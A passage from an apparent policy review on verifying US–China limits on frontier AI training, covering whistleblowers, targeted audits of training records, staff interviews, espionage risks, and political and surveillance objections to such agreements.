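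A flaw in a monitoring device can compromise every copy at once, but it doesn't affect an engineer who knows about a forbidden run, so Amodo wants to combine technical checks with whistleblowers, audits and intelligence. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists whistleblower protections as a way for employees to credibly confirm their employers' claims about AI. These protections can therefore help an honest prover support its claims, as well as help expose false ones.

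Human sources are most useful where random sampling is weak. In the Llama run, 300 random audits would have a 0.3% chance of finding a single false segment. If a source named the right day, auditing 300 of that day's roughly 1,500 segments would raise the chance to 20%. An agreement could therefore let the verifier choose some of the segments to audit and have the rest drawn at random. If the prover couldn't tell which were which, the verifier could act on a tip without exposing its source.

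Interviews can test whether a record is genuine. Engineers who worked on a real run will remember its worst failures and why the data changed. Inspectors could question them separately and compare their answers with the committed record. Staff defending an invented run would all have to learn the same false history. A prover could still coach its staff, and a careless question could lead an engineer to reveal a trade secret.

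These sources have major weaknesses between rival states. An American who reports a secret military project to a Chinese inspector, or a Chinese engineer who reports one to an American inspector, may be committing a serious crime. A treaty could require each country to protect people who report violations to a joint body, but it could hardly make them believe the promise. Intelligence services could also plant false witnesses. An accusation that rests only on secret intelligence is hard to settle, since the accuser may be unwilling to show its evidence. Such leads are most useful for identifying particular records that both sides can then examine.

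### Doubts about whether it would work, and whether it should

Daley's main objection is that solving one problem can make another worse. A state that fears espionage restricts access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter proof, which requires more access. Better technology may not break this cycle, because the AI that detects cheating can also extract more secrets from the same data.

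Another objection is that AI has nothing like the physical measurements used in nuclear inspections. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that trained experts can check those measurements against objective standards, while there is no accepted way to detect an AI system's potential harms in advance. This is a strong argument against treaties that require proof that a model is safe, but a weaker one against limits on computation, because chips, electricity and network traffic are all physical. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of detection and enforcement methods, acknowledges that legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles may prevent an agreement before technical ones do. It also leaves open how each country would check the other's domestic enforcement.

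Others doubt that such an agreement is desirable. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, supports dialogue with China but insists it must not "drift toward global governance". Trump argues that regulation could let China overtake the United States, and has said that the nation that leads in AI "wins". If that is right, the leading state gives up a great deal by agreeing to be monitored. Daley accepts this reasoning and expects that state to stay out if it believes its lead will be large and lasting. *America First*, a commentary on the July statement, asks whether the United States could pace AI development alone, assuming no other country can produce a frontier model. This would avoid foreign inspections, but only while that assumption held.

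*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that governments or others could use verification mechanisms to do harm, and that research on these mechanisms could show people how to evade them. A system that records what every large cluster does would help a government control its own companies or citizens.

Supporters reply that refusing to build the tools is also risky. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* uses the exchange to show how doubt about a rival can prevent restraint that both sides might want. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact could work without trust if it set shared warning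 signs and enforceable brakes.

Preparation could start before either government has decided. The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks that would be too slow for AI and suggests short cycles of testing, perhaps beginning with separate national or unofficial exercises. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking AI development would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors overcame. It recommends building an incomplete system early, with the legal powers and precedents to close its gaps quickly once the political will exists.
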